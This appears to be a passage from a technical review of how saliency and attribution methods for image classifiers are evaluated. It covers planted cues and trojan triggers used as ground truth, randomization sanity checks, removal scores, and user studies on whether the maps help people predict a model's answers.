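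This test can give a correct map a low score. If the network recognizes the emoji by its mouth, a map that marks only the mouth is correct but correlates weakly with the whole patch. Negative attributions inside the patch also lower the correlation, even if they are large. The test favors occlusion, because a trigger is compact enough for a moving mask to cover. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

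Still, the task was easy in other respects. Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, and the experimenters supplied photographs that contained the trigger. A developer looking for an unknown fault may have no such photographs.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use triggers to repair the removal test. They have the original of every photograph to which a trigger was added, so they replace the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels of the original and check whether the network returns to its normal answer. If the map marks the trigger, the replacement restores the real photograph, with no black squares or blur. But this needs a clean copy of each image, which nobody has for a cue that was in the photograph from the start.

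### Cues that the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether a map can reveal a cue to someone who is not already looking for it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it switched the model's prediction to that class for more than 85 percent of other images, and as normal if each of the three cues switched fewer than 10 percent.

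The four methods tested (Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) marked the tag when it was in the image. The similarity between the hand X-ray maps and an ideal map of the tag, where 1 means identical, was 0.65 to 0.67 for three of the methods and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation. None reliably revealed the blur.

The maps also marked the tag when the model ignored it. For normal models of the hand X-rays, the similarity to the ideal map was still between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dog photographs, Gradient scored 0.76 on models that ignored the tag and 0.71 on models that relied on it. A bright tag in one of these maps is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

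If an X-ray has no tag, the user has to notice something odd about its map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of normal and tag-reliant models on such images and found similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except Guided Backpropagation, which scored 0.75. They conclude that the maps would not alert a user. But by their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean that two maps look only weakly alike, so the maps did differ for most methods. The difficulty is that a user normally has only one model and no normal one to compare it with.

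Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that such maps can contain usable information. They trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, all on simple images of shapes. They then trained a second network to identify from a heat map which kind of model had produced it. On maps from models it had not seen, its accuracy was 80 percent when the cue was a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for noise, against 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was also 84 to 90 percent on images of the affected class that did not contain the cue.

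People often could not see these differences. The cue was "unknown" only in a limited sense, because the second network had learned from 70 models with that cue. Someone who could assemble such a collection would already know what to look for.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticize the similarity measure. In their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for marking a known cue, while ideal maps scored 1. Such a small gap makes the scores hard to interpret, though the simple images of shapes may exaggerate the problem.

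Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People shown no explanation gave the faulty models a median rating of 4. The median was 3 among people shown SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been told about possible planted cues. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models.

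### Newer tests

More recent work still depends on knowing what to look for. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier trained to distinguish cats from automobiles, using photographs in which every automobile image had a small white marker in its top left corner. The classifier was 98 percent accurate on marked test images and 63 percent accurate on clean ones. On marked images, 96 percent of Gradient maps and 100 percent of Grad-CAM maps had their highest point at the marker.

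On clean images, these figures were 56 and 92 percent. These images had no marker, but the classifier probably still used that corner, treating an empty one as a sign of a cat. Grad-CAM's maps would then be right, though they would puzzle anyone who did not know about the marker. Zhou and colleagues found the same difficulty with missing evidence. The textbook concludes that maps can expose a shortcut "only if you know to check".

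Two other tests vary how strongly the model relies on the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests a method that traces a prediction back to pixels of the training images. The method increasingly marked a planted patch as the patch became more common in training. In *Hide and Seek* (2026), one concept-based method failed on photographs of faces. As the classifier came to depend on a shortcut, its accuracy on clean images fell, and attributions to the images' real content should have fallen too. Instead, they tended to rise (their correlation with accuracy was −0.84) and were largest when the classifier depended entirely on the shortcut.

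Looking at many maps together may help find unknown cues, since a pattern that is faint in one image can stand out across thousands. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the attributions within each recognizable part of an image and collects them in a table. This exposed planted shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks blocks of the image by attribution over a whole dataset and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses the maps only to suggest which regions to examine, then tests those regions directly by intervening on them inside the trained model and checking whether its performance changes.

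### Do artificial networks resemble trained ones?

Zhang and colleagues concede that their hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one. Its colour detector counts pixels of the orange (255, 127, 0) but not (254, 127, 0), which looks exactly the same. Such a small difference would hardly change a trained network's output. The erratic channels are just as abrupt, since they respond equally strongly to near-black and bright pink. Ordinary networks probably respond more gradually, so the correlation of 0.02 for insertion may overstate the damage black pixels do in practice.

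Zhang and colleagues argue that a method which fails in a controlled setting may be unreliable elsewhere. This is reasonable as a warning. A failure on one artificial network disproves the claim that a method works on every network, but it does not show how often the method fails on trained ones. The failure may even be due to a peculiarity of the artificial network, whose colour detectors each peak sharply at a single value. The gradient at that value depends on how the software handles the kink.

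The experiments with planted cues answer much of this objection for attribution methods. Zhou, Casper, Adebayo and their colleagues all trained their networks on data in the usual way, and the methods still missed cues or marked irrelevant regions. The cues were artificial, but many were stronger and more sharply defined than those in real data, which should have made them easier to find.

The objection has more force for removal scores. These three groups did not compute removal scores for their maps, so their results don't show whether the maps with better scores were more accurate. The direct evidence comes mainly from the colour-counting network and its eight methods. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) could extend it with software that pairs hand-built networks with trained versions that do the same tasks. In one task, a second input cancels the effect of the first, as a fever-reducing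 drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. Computing removal scores for both versions would help to show whether the disagreements found in hand-built networks also occur in trained ones.

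## Guided Backpropagation: good removal scores, little response to randomized weights

In the X-ray experiment, Guided Backpropagation marked the hospital tag most clearly, but on X-rays without a tag its maps differed least between normal and tag-reliant models. In more general tests, it scores better than Gradient, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients on one removal test, but its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's learned weights.

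### Why the map looks like the photograph

An ordinary gradient travels back from the output to the input. At each ReLU unit, it gets through only if the unit was active, meaning that the unit's own input was positive when the network processed the image. Guided Backpropagation adds the condition that the returning signal must be positive too. If z is the unit's input and R is the signal returning from the layer above, then

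Gradient passes on R if z > 0, and otherwise 0

Guided Backpropagation passes on R if z > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0

The extra condition makes the maps much cleaner and easier to read. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue that this is because the method partly redraws the input image, and that this redrawing has little to do with the network's decision.

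A network with one pixel y and four hidden units shows how this can happen:

f(y) = relu(y) − relu(y) + relu(−y) − relu(−y)

The output is 0 whatever the pixel's value. If y = 1, the first two units are active, and the signals returning to them are 1 and −1. These cancel, so the gradient is correctly 0. Guided Backpropagation discards the −1 and returns 1. If y = −1, the last two units are active. Guided Backpropagation again keeps only the positive signal, multiplies it by the weight of −1 between the pixel and the unit, and returns −1. The map therefore shows the sign of a pixel that has no effect on the output.

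Nie and colleagues prove a similar result for a convolutional network with random weights. Its first layer multiplies each small image patch by many random patterns, called filters. A filter is active when this product is positive, so the average of the active filters resembles the patch. The Gradient method multiplies each active filter by a random weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum is noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so the filters add up to a picture of the patch.

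Smaller filters mean that fewer are needed for an accurate copy. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours are enough. A network without local filters gave a less recognizable picture, even with 70,000 hidden units, than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

In a trained network, the copy is only partial because the early filters have learned to respond mainly to edges, so plain areas are missing. Nie and colleagues very slightly changed a photograph of a panda so that a trained VGG-16 network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The Gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

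Another experiment mixed trained and random layers. When the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the map was almost the same whether the later layers were trained or random. With fewer trained convolutional layers, more of the background appeared. Guided Backpropagation therefore responds mostly to the learned filters that pick out edges and other patterns, and hardly at all to the layers that turn those patterns into a class.

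### Randomizing weights and labels

The parameter randomization test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Its main version, cascading randomization, works as follows:

1. The experimenter computes a map of one image for the trained network.
2. The experimenter replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers and computes the map again.
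3. The experimenter randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until every layer is random.
4. At each stage, the experimenter compares the new map with the original.

Another version randomizes one layer and leaves the rest trained, which helps show which layers a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 stages, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

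They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the attributions, one using signed values and one using absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness and pattern of corresponding patches, and the fourth was a correlation between edge directions in the two maps.

Guided Backpropagation maps did not change no matter how many layers were randomized. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps, which are the product of the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, because on Inception v3 the structural similarity between its maps before and after randomization stayed about as high as it did for Guided Backpropagation.

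The result for Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input also depends on the measure. Their signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the rank correlation of absolute values stayed well above zero. The outline of a photographed bird was still visible in the maps after several stages of randomization.

That outline comes from the photograph. Both methods multiply by the input (or its difference from the reference), which doesn't depend on the weights. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left this multiplication out of Integrated Gradients. The maps for Inception then looked random after a few layers were randomized, and their structural similarity to the original was about half that of the standard version. On a language model that classified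 film-review sentences, the attributions from both versions changed completely. A word's attribution is the sum of many positive and negative values, one for each number in the word's internal vector, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that summing them largely cancels out the effect of the multiplication.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels until its accuracy on those labels exceeded 95 percent. Such a network has memorized its training images and can only guess on new ones. If a method produces similar maps for this network and a normally trained one, the maps cannot be showing what the normal network learned about the relation between images and labels. Guided Backpropagation's maps of digits changed in this test, but they still gave positive attributions to most of the digit.

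An edge detector uses no model, yet its output closely resembles some attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps most similar to that output came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which also responded least to randomization.

### Blurred patches reverse the ranking

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, ran a removal test and the randomization test on the same methods, using three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 photographs. For the removal test, they made a blurred copy of each photograph and used it to replace, one at a time, the 30 small regions with the highest average attribution. The regions were 8 pixels wide in one version of the test and 15 in another.

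In the removal test, the classifiers' confidence fell substantially faster with Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation than with Gradient, Gradient times Input or Integrated Gradients. The order reversed in the randomization test, where Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed much more similar to the originals than the three gradient methods' maps did.

Part of Guided Backpropagation's success may come from the choice of blur. Blurring keeps a region's colours but removes its texture and softens its edges, so it changes a patch of fur a lot and a patch of clear sky very little. A method that redraws edges and textures will give its highest ranks to the regions that blurring damages most, whether or not the network relied on them. An edge detector would have been a useful comparison, but Binder and colleagues did not include one.

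The advantage disappears when individual pixels are replaced with the dataset's average colour, as *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* did. The table shows that paper's results for ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the structural similarity between a method's maps for the correct class and for a random other class.

| Method | Deletion area (low is good) | Insertion area (high is good) | Highest point inside the object's box | Similarity of maps for two classes |
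|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.107 | 0.106 | 71% | 0.381 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.086 | 0.105 | 70% | 0.541 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.126 | 77% | 0.489 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.134 | 0.126 | 89% | 0.955 |

Guided Backpropagation has the worst deletion area of the four methods. It also had the worst deletion area on photographs of pets (0.235, against 0.149 to 0.194 for the others) and flowers (0.144, against 0.087 to 0.093), but the best insertion area on both datasets. Whether it has a "good removal score" therefore depends on the replacement value, the size of the regions, and whether the experimenter removes parts or restores them.

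The last column is consistent with the randomization test. To explain a different class, a method starts from a different set of output-layer weights, which is much like randomizing only the output layer. Guided Backpropagation's map stays nearly the same in both cases. The map's highest point is usually on the object, but that would also be true of a simple drawing of the object.

### Why noise passes the randomization test

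Binder and colleagues give two reasons why the rankings disagree. One is that the similarity measures favour noisy maps. For corresponding patches of two maps A and B, the structural similarity is

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose the means are equal, so that the first fraction is 1, both variances are 0.05 and C₂ is 0.001. If the patches have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.025 and the similarity is 0.051/0.101 = 0.50. If they are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the similarity is 0.001/0.101 = 0.01.

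A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect result without using the network. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as the covariance is not negative, the similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero. They show that rank correlation and the squared difference between normalized maps have the same weakness.

Gradient is deterministic, but in deep ReLU networks its values vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does. Randomizing the weights replaces one noisy pattern with another, so the low similarity between them could mean that the map shows what the network has learned, or only that it is noisy. Computing each map twice on an unchanged network would expose a method that returned random numbers, but it would not detect the noisiness of Gradient, which gives the same map both times.

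Testing robustness to input noise can help interpret a randomization result. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, slight noise in the input changed Ra-NEM's maps little, while randomizing the weights changed them almost completely. Together, these results are better evidence than the randomization result alone, because a noise-like map would probably have changed in both tests.

### What survives when the top layers are random

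The other reason is that cascading randomization starts at the top and at first leaves the lower layers unchanged. Suppose the network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the randomized upper layers. If φ does not respond to some part of the image, f cannot respond to it either, whatever g is. A correct map should leave that part out both before and after randomization, so the two maps should partly agree.

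Binder and colleagues randomized only the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, using five different sets of random numbers. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still marked facial features and the outline of a fish, and left out skin, grass and the surface of a lake.

Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. Consider one unit in the lowest randomized layer. It receives n_L strong signals and n_S weak ones, and every strong signal is at least K times as large as every weak one. If the strong signals' total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak signals contribute more is at most

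1/2 − arctan(K / √(n_S/n_L)) / π

With K = 10, this is about 3 percent when there are equal numbers of strong and weak signals, and about 10 percent when there are ten times as many weak signals as strong ones. The proof covers a single unit, but Binder and colleagues saw the same tendency in whole networks.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones. The relevance-propagation map hardly changed, which was correct because the network's behavior hardly changed either.

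A method can therefore do worse on the randomization test because its maps are more accurate. This argument works well for the early stages of the cascade, but it is a weaker defense of Guided Backpropagation at the last stage, when every layer is random and nothing learned remains. Adebayo and colleagues found that its map still looked like the original at that stage. Strong edges may well dominate a random network's computation too, so similar maps might be correct for both networks. But such a map can't show what the trained network learned, because it would look the same if the network had learned nothing.

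*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows that similar maps can also come from different calculations. It describes gradients and relevance propagation as weighted collections of paths that lead back from the output to the input, and measures the distance between two such collections. Under cascading randomization, this distance separated trained networks from randomized ones even where their maps looked alike. The weights affected the calculation, but much of the effect disappeared when the method summed the paths into one number per pixel. This result supports the method's calculation more than it supports the map people look at.

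### A minimum requirement

Defenders of the randomization test can reply that it wasn't meant to rank methods. Adebayo and colleagues present it as a check to run before using a method, and write that they do not intend "a verdict on existing methods". They say a method that fails is unsuitable for tasks that depend on the learned weights, such as debugging a model, although its maps might still reveal something about the network's architecture. A method that passes has only met a minimum requirement.

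Binder and colleagues largely accept this. They agree that randomizing the weights should change the map, and they would keep the test as a yes-or-no check of whether it does. But they object to using how similar the map stays after randomization to choose between methods that pass.

A yes-or-no check still needs a threshold above zero similarity, because some of the network's behaviour survives randomization. Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only in the parts of the image that the network responds to, and leaving out what passes through skip connections. They concede that this is hard to define in general and would have to be adapted to each architecture.

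The threshold may also depend on the task. Binder and colleagues cite work by Yona and Greenfeld in which some methods seemed to fail because of the task, not because they ignored the weights. For example, if every picture shows one object on a blank background, correct maps of two very different networks might both mark the object.

### Neither result implies the other

A good removal score does not show that a map depends on what the model learned. The test uses only one network, so it cannot show what the map would have been for another. In the linear example with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the map (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) had the best possible deletion area, 0.33, but someone could have written down that map without seeing the model. If training had produced the weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 instead, the same map would have had the worst possible area, 0.67.

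With photographs, it is often easy to guess which pixels a classifier relies on. Accurate classifiers usually rely at least partly on the main object, which can be found without the classifier. A map that simply outlines that object may therefore score well on many networks.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026), a study of attribution maps for video classifiers, grades random maps and, as a useful further control, a map that always marks the centre of the frame. If a method scores no higher than the centre map, its score may show only that people tend to film things in the middle of the frame. The study also checks whether its own maps change with the weights and with the class.

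An attribution map can get a good removal score even if the network cannot do its task. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the infidelity of Integrated Gradients, where lower is better, while they randomized Inception. Averaged over ten images, it was 2.84 for the trained network and 0.06 after they randomized the output layer, which left the network unable to classify anything. It rose above 12 million after they randomized more layers. Infidelity is a squared error in the units of the output, so these jumps may largely reflect the size of the network's outputs. The score of 0.06 means that the changes predicted from the map were close to the actual changes in output.

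A method can pass the randomization test even if its maps don't agree with output changes. Suppose a method passes, and someone reverses the sign of every attribution in all its maps. The signed rank correlation and structural similarity between the trained and randomized versions stay the same, because both maps have been reversed. But the removal order is also reversed, so a map that had the best deletion area now has the worst.

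Gradient shows the same gap as reversed maps, but it is a method people actually use. It passes the randomization test and gives the lowest similarity between classes in the table above, yet it did substantially worse than Guided Backpropagation in Binder and colleagues' blurred-patch test.

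## Whether higher-scoring maps help people predict a model

Removal scores and the randomization test don't involve people, so a method could do well on both and still produce maps that people learn nothing from.

### Learning to predict a classifier

For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and taught them to predict an image classifier's answers. They excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or an easy check question. This left about 240 people for each of three tasks, or about 30 per group.

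Each participant completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five images and the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images. Six groups also saw attribution maps while studying, with a different method for each group, and one group saw no maps. The last group saw maps of what tends to catch the eye, computed from the image alone without using the classifier. This control was included in case seeing any map at all made people pay more attention.

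Participants did not see maps during the tests. If they had, a method could have done well just by revealing the model's answer, as would the hypothetical system that highlights punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong.

The first task used a classifier of huskies and wolves that relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape, so participants had to notice details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The third used red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, which the classifier often confused. For the two animal tasks, Colin and colleagues chose images so that the classifier was wrong half the time. A participant who simply named the right animal would therefore score 50 percent.

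They measured usefulness as a ratio:

usefulness = accuracy of people trained with maps / accuracy of people trained without maps

Accuracy here means agreement with the classifier, whether or not the classifier was right. On the husky task, people who trained with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 82.5 percent of the classifier's answers on average, compared with 61.6 percent for people who trained without maps, a ratio of 1.34. The table shows this ratio for all the groups, with an asterisk marking a statistically significant improvement over no maps.

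| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Maps clearly can help, and the unrelated maps show that the benefit did not come from people paying extra attention. But the best method depended on the task. Gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies but among the most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because its maps are speckled, which suits the fine veins of a leaf but breaks a large area of snow into separate dots and hides the simple rule. Grad-CAM's coarse maps are better suited to large areas than to fine detail.

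None of the methods helped with the foxes. SmoothGrad was the only one that helped significantly on both of the other tasks.

### Comparing usefulness with the deletion area

Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its deletion area and found a weak, possibly negative relation. The least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks were among those with the best deletion scores. Insertion area and the faithfulness correlation predicted usefulness no better. Deletion scores on the fox task also did not predict that the maps would fail to help there.

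One reason for this gap is that deletion area does not depend on how a map looks. Gomez and colleagues showed that rescaling a map's values can shrink its bright region to a dot without changing the deletion area, but someone looking at the dot may miss most of what the map ranks highly. Another reason is that a removal score concerns one image at a time. To predict the classifier on new images, people need a rule that holds across images, and fifteen correct maps may not suggest such a rule.

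The possible negative relation is much less certain. With six methods, a correlation has to be above 0.81 or below -0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Combining the three tasks gives 18 points, but the ratios are not comparable between tasks. People trained without maps already predicted about 75 percent of the classifier's answers on leaves, so even perfect predictions would have given a ratio of about 1.33, below the 1.34 that Grad-CAM reached on huskies.

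Small differences within a task are also unreliable. Each ratio comes from about 30 people who made 21 predictions each, so chance alone would move a group's accuracy by one or two percentage points. On leaves, Integrated Gradients has an asterisk and Grad-CAM does not, but their accuracies differ by less than one point. On huskies, Grad-CAM and the two least useful methods differ by about 17 points, which chance is much less likely to explain.

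The deletion scores bring their own uncertainty, since another replacement value might have produced a different relation with usefulness.

The participants were mostly non-experts, and they saw only 15 training images and two possible answers. An engineer who works with one model for a week might learn more from a detailed map, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the most useful method may differ between novices and experts. Their results are good evidence against choosing a method for novices by its deletion area. They do not show that making maps more faithful makes them less useful, or that no removal score could predict usefulness for other people and tasks.

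### Where the model looks and what it sees

Colin and colleagues explain the fox result by saying that a map shows which part of an image the classifier relies on, but not which feature of that part. A map may mark a fox's ears without showing whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour. In the husky photographs, people can almost infer the rule from the location alone, because they can see that the marked area is snow.

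To test this, they cut out the regions that each method ranked highest and used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the regions from the two classes. The fox regions had similarities of 0.38 to 0.41, compared with 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves. Across methods and tasks, greater similarity was associated with lower usefulness.

This fits their explanation. They also suggest that maps may stop helping above a certain similarity, but one of their own results is hard to reconcile with that. Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.41 on leaves, as high as any method on foxes, yet its maps helped significantly. Half the fox images were ones that the classifier got wrong, so another possible explanation for the fox result is that these mistakes followed no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples. Participants could then have failed even if the maps had shown exactly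 what the classifier used.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared maps with example images, which do show content. For each image, some participants saw the three training images from the predicted class that were closest to that image in the classifier's internal representation. If the classifier called a bird a lorikeet, they saw three lorikeets and could check whether the bird looked like them.

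The task differed from Colin and colleagues'. Participants saw an image, the classifier's answer and its confidence, and decided whether the answer was right. The study had 320 lay users, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for photographs of dog breeds. The classifier got a third of the images right, made ordinary mistakes on another third, and got the last third wrong because the researchers had slightly altered the pixels.

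| Shown with the answer and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest training images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with those images than with no explanation. Three pictures of the wrong breed can look very much like the dog being classified, so such images help only people who can see the relevant difference.

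The results also depend on the mix of images, because people shown explanations tended to accept the classifier's answer more often, which lowers accuracy when two thirds of the answers are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered images to match how often each kind occurs in the original datasets, where most answers are right. On dog breeds, people shown the nearest images then reached 82.9 percent, slightly better than the 81.1 percent achieved by accepting or rejecting the classifier's answers based on its confidence alone, while people shown maps did worse than that.

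On ImageNet, the reweighted results were more favorable to the maps, with all three kinds scoring about 6 to 8 points higher than the classifier alone. But one of the three came from a separate network that finds the most noticeable object and doesn't use the classifier at all. A map can therefore help people catch mistakes without depending on anything the classifier learned, perhaps by directing their attention to the object.

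### Overlap with boxes is not a removal score

Nguyen and colleagues also report that three automatic scores correlated poorly with users' accuracy. These scores measure how well a map matches a box that a person drew around the object. One checks whether the map's highest point is inside the box, and the other two measure how much the marked area overlaps with it. The study did not compute any removal scores, so this result is not evidence against them. The strongest correlation with accuracy was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

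These results show that whether a map marks the object is a poor guide to whether it helps. Of the methods in the study, Extremal Perturbation is the most closely related to removal scores. It searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence high when everything else is blurred, so its maps are designed to do well on something like sufficiency. Yet on dog breeds, these maps made people significantly less accurate than no map. This is suggestive, but it cannot establish how removal scores relate to accuracy without those scores for both methods.

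The study of experts was much smaller. Five researchers with Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0 percent, and six with nearest images averaged 76.7 percent. A t-test on the reported averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.05 if it assumes the two groups vary equally. But the Grad-CAM group varied much more, and a t-test that allows for this gives about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited people who already knew the kind of explanation they would be using, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

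### Two studies from 2026 that measured both

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) compared removal scores more directly with people's predictions of the model's answers, in a pilot study with 33 participants. They tested classifiers that divide a photograph of a bird into parts and report how much each part contributed to the answer. They removed and restored the parts in order of contribution and measured the improvement over a random order. Participants separately tried to predict the classifiers' answers.

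| Classifier | Deletion gain over random | Insertion gain over random | Answers people predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 15.7 | 16.7 | 51.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 12.0 | 10.4 | 33.3% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9 | 2.0 | 46.5% |

IsoPartFormer, the classifier the study introduces, ranked first on every measure. It processes each part separately, so its explanation cannot attribute evidence from elsewhere in the image to that part. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that faithful explanations make a model easier to predict. But people predicted PDiscoFormer much less well than ProtoViT, even though PDiscoFormer had much better removal scores.

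Three classifiers are too few to show whether there is a relation. The percentages are consistent with 99 answers per classifier, or three per person. If that is the count, IsoPartFormer's lead over ProtoViT is only five answers. Each explanation also belongs to a different classifier, and some classifiers may be easier to predict regardless of the explanation.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, found a similar pattern for methods that explain a prediction through concepts, such as a yellow beak. They showed 58 participants a highlighted concept and asked them to pick the matching set from five sets of example images. Their own method had the best removal scores on ResNet-50, and participants matched its concepts correctly most often, 72 percent of the time. But of the two older methods, MCD had better scores than ACE when concepts were removed or restored, and participants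 matched MCD's concepts correctly only 34 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ACE.

Elisha and colleagues say their results support the idea that faithful explanations are easier to understand. That may be true of their method, but the reversal between the other two methods is evidence against a general rule. In addition, the task measures whether people recognize a concept, and someone could recognize every yellow beak without being able to predict the classifier's answer.

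### Ratings are not predictions

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than testing what they learned from it. Hase and Bansal (2020) did both in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, with 32 students who made 2,166 predictions about two classifiers. One classifier labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

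The study tested students in two ways. In one test, they studied examples and predicted the model's answers on new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and tried again. In the other, they saw an input and the model's answer and predicted whether an edit to the input would change the answer, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8 points. On film reviews, the gain was only 1.0 point, with a margin of 9.6. None of the other four methods clearly helped across both tests on either kind of data.

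Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. LIME had the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78, although it hardly improved students' predictions there. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for the income data. Higher ratings may therefore go with modestly better predictions, but these results don't justify using ratings in place of a prediction test.

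Colin and colleagues criticize the order of the tests. Students always predicted without explanations first, so practice could account for some of their later improvement. Colin and colleagues avoided this by putting people with and without maps in separate groups.

A more recent study includes ratings and removal scores but no prediction test. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students Gradient maps from three versions of each of two image classifiers. One version had ordinary training. Another was trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, which makes Gradient maps cleaner. The third combined this training with smoothing inside the network.

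Students rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.1 for ordinary training, 3.0 for resistant training and 3.3 with smoothing. The ROAD scores, where higher is better, changed much less. In the same order, they were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 for pictures of clothing, and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 for small photographs.

The students' trust in the classifications also rose, from 2.0 to 3.1, although the resistant versions were about 10 percentage points less accurate on ordinary test images. The students were rating individual classifications, so they may not have been wrong to trust them. But their ratings rose even though removal scores were almost unchanged, and Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether the students could predict any of the versions better.

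### Language models in place of participants

Testing people is slow, so some researchers have replaced them with other models. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues, who used word attributions to guide the training of a second model and checked whether this helped it reproduce the first model's answers. In a newer approach, researchers put examples and explanations into a language model's prompt and have it predict the classifier's answers on new texts.

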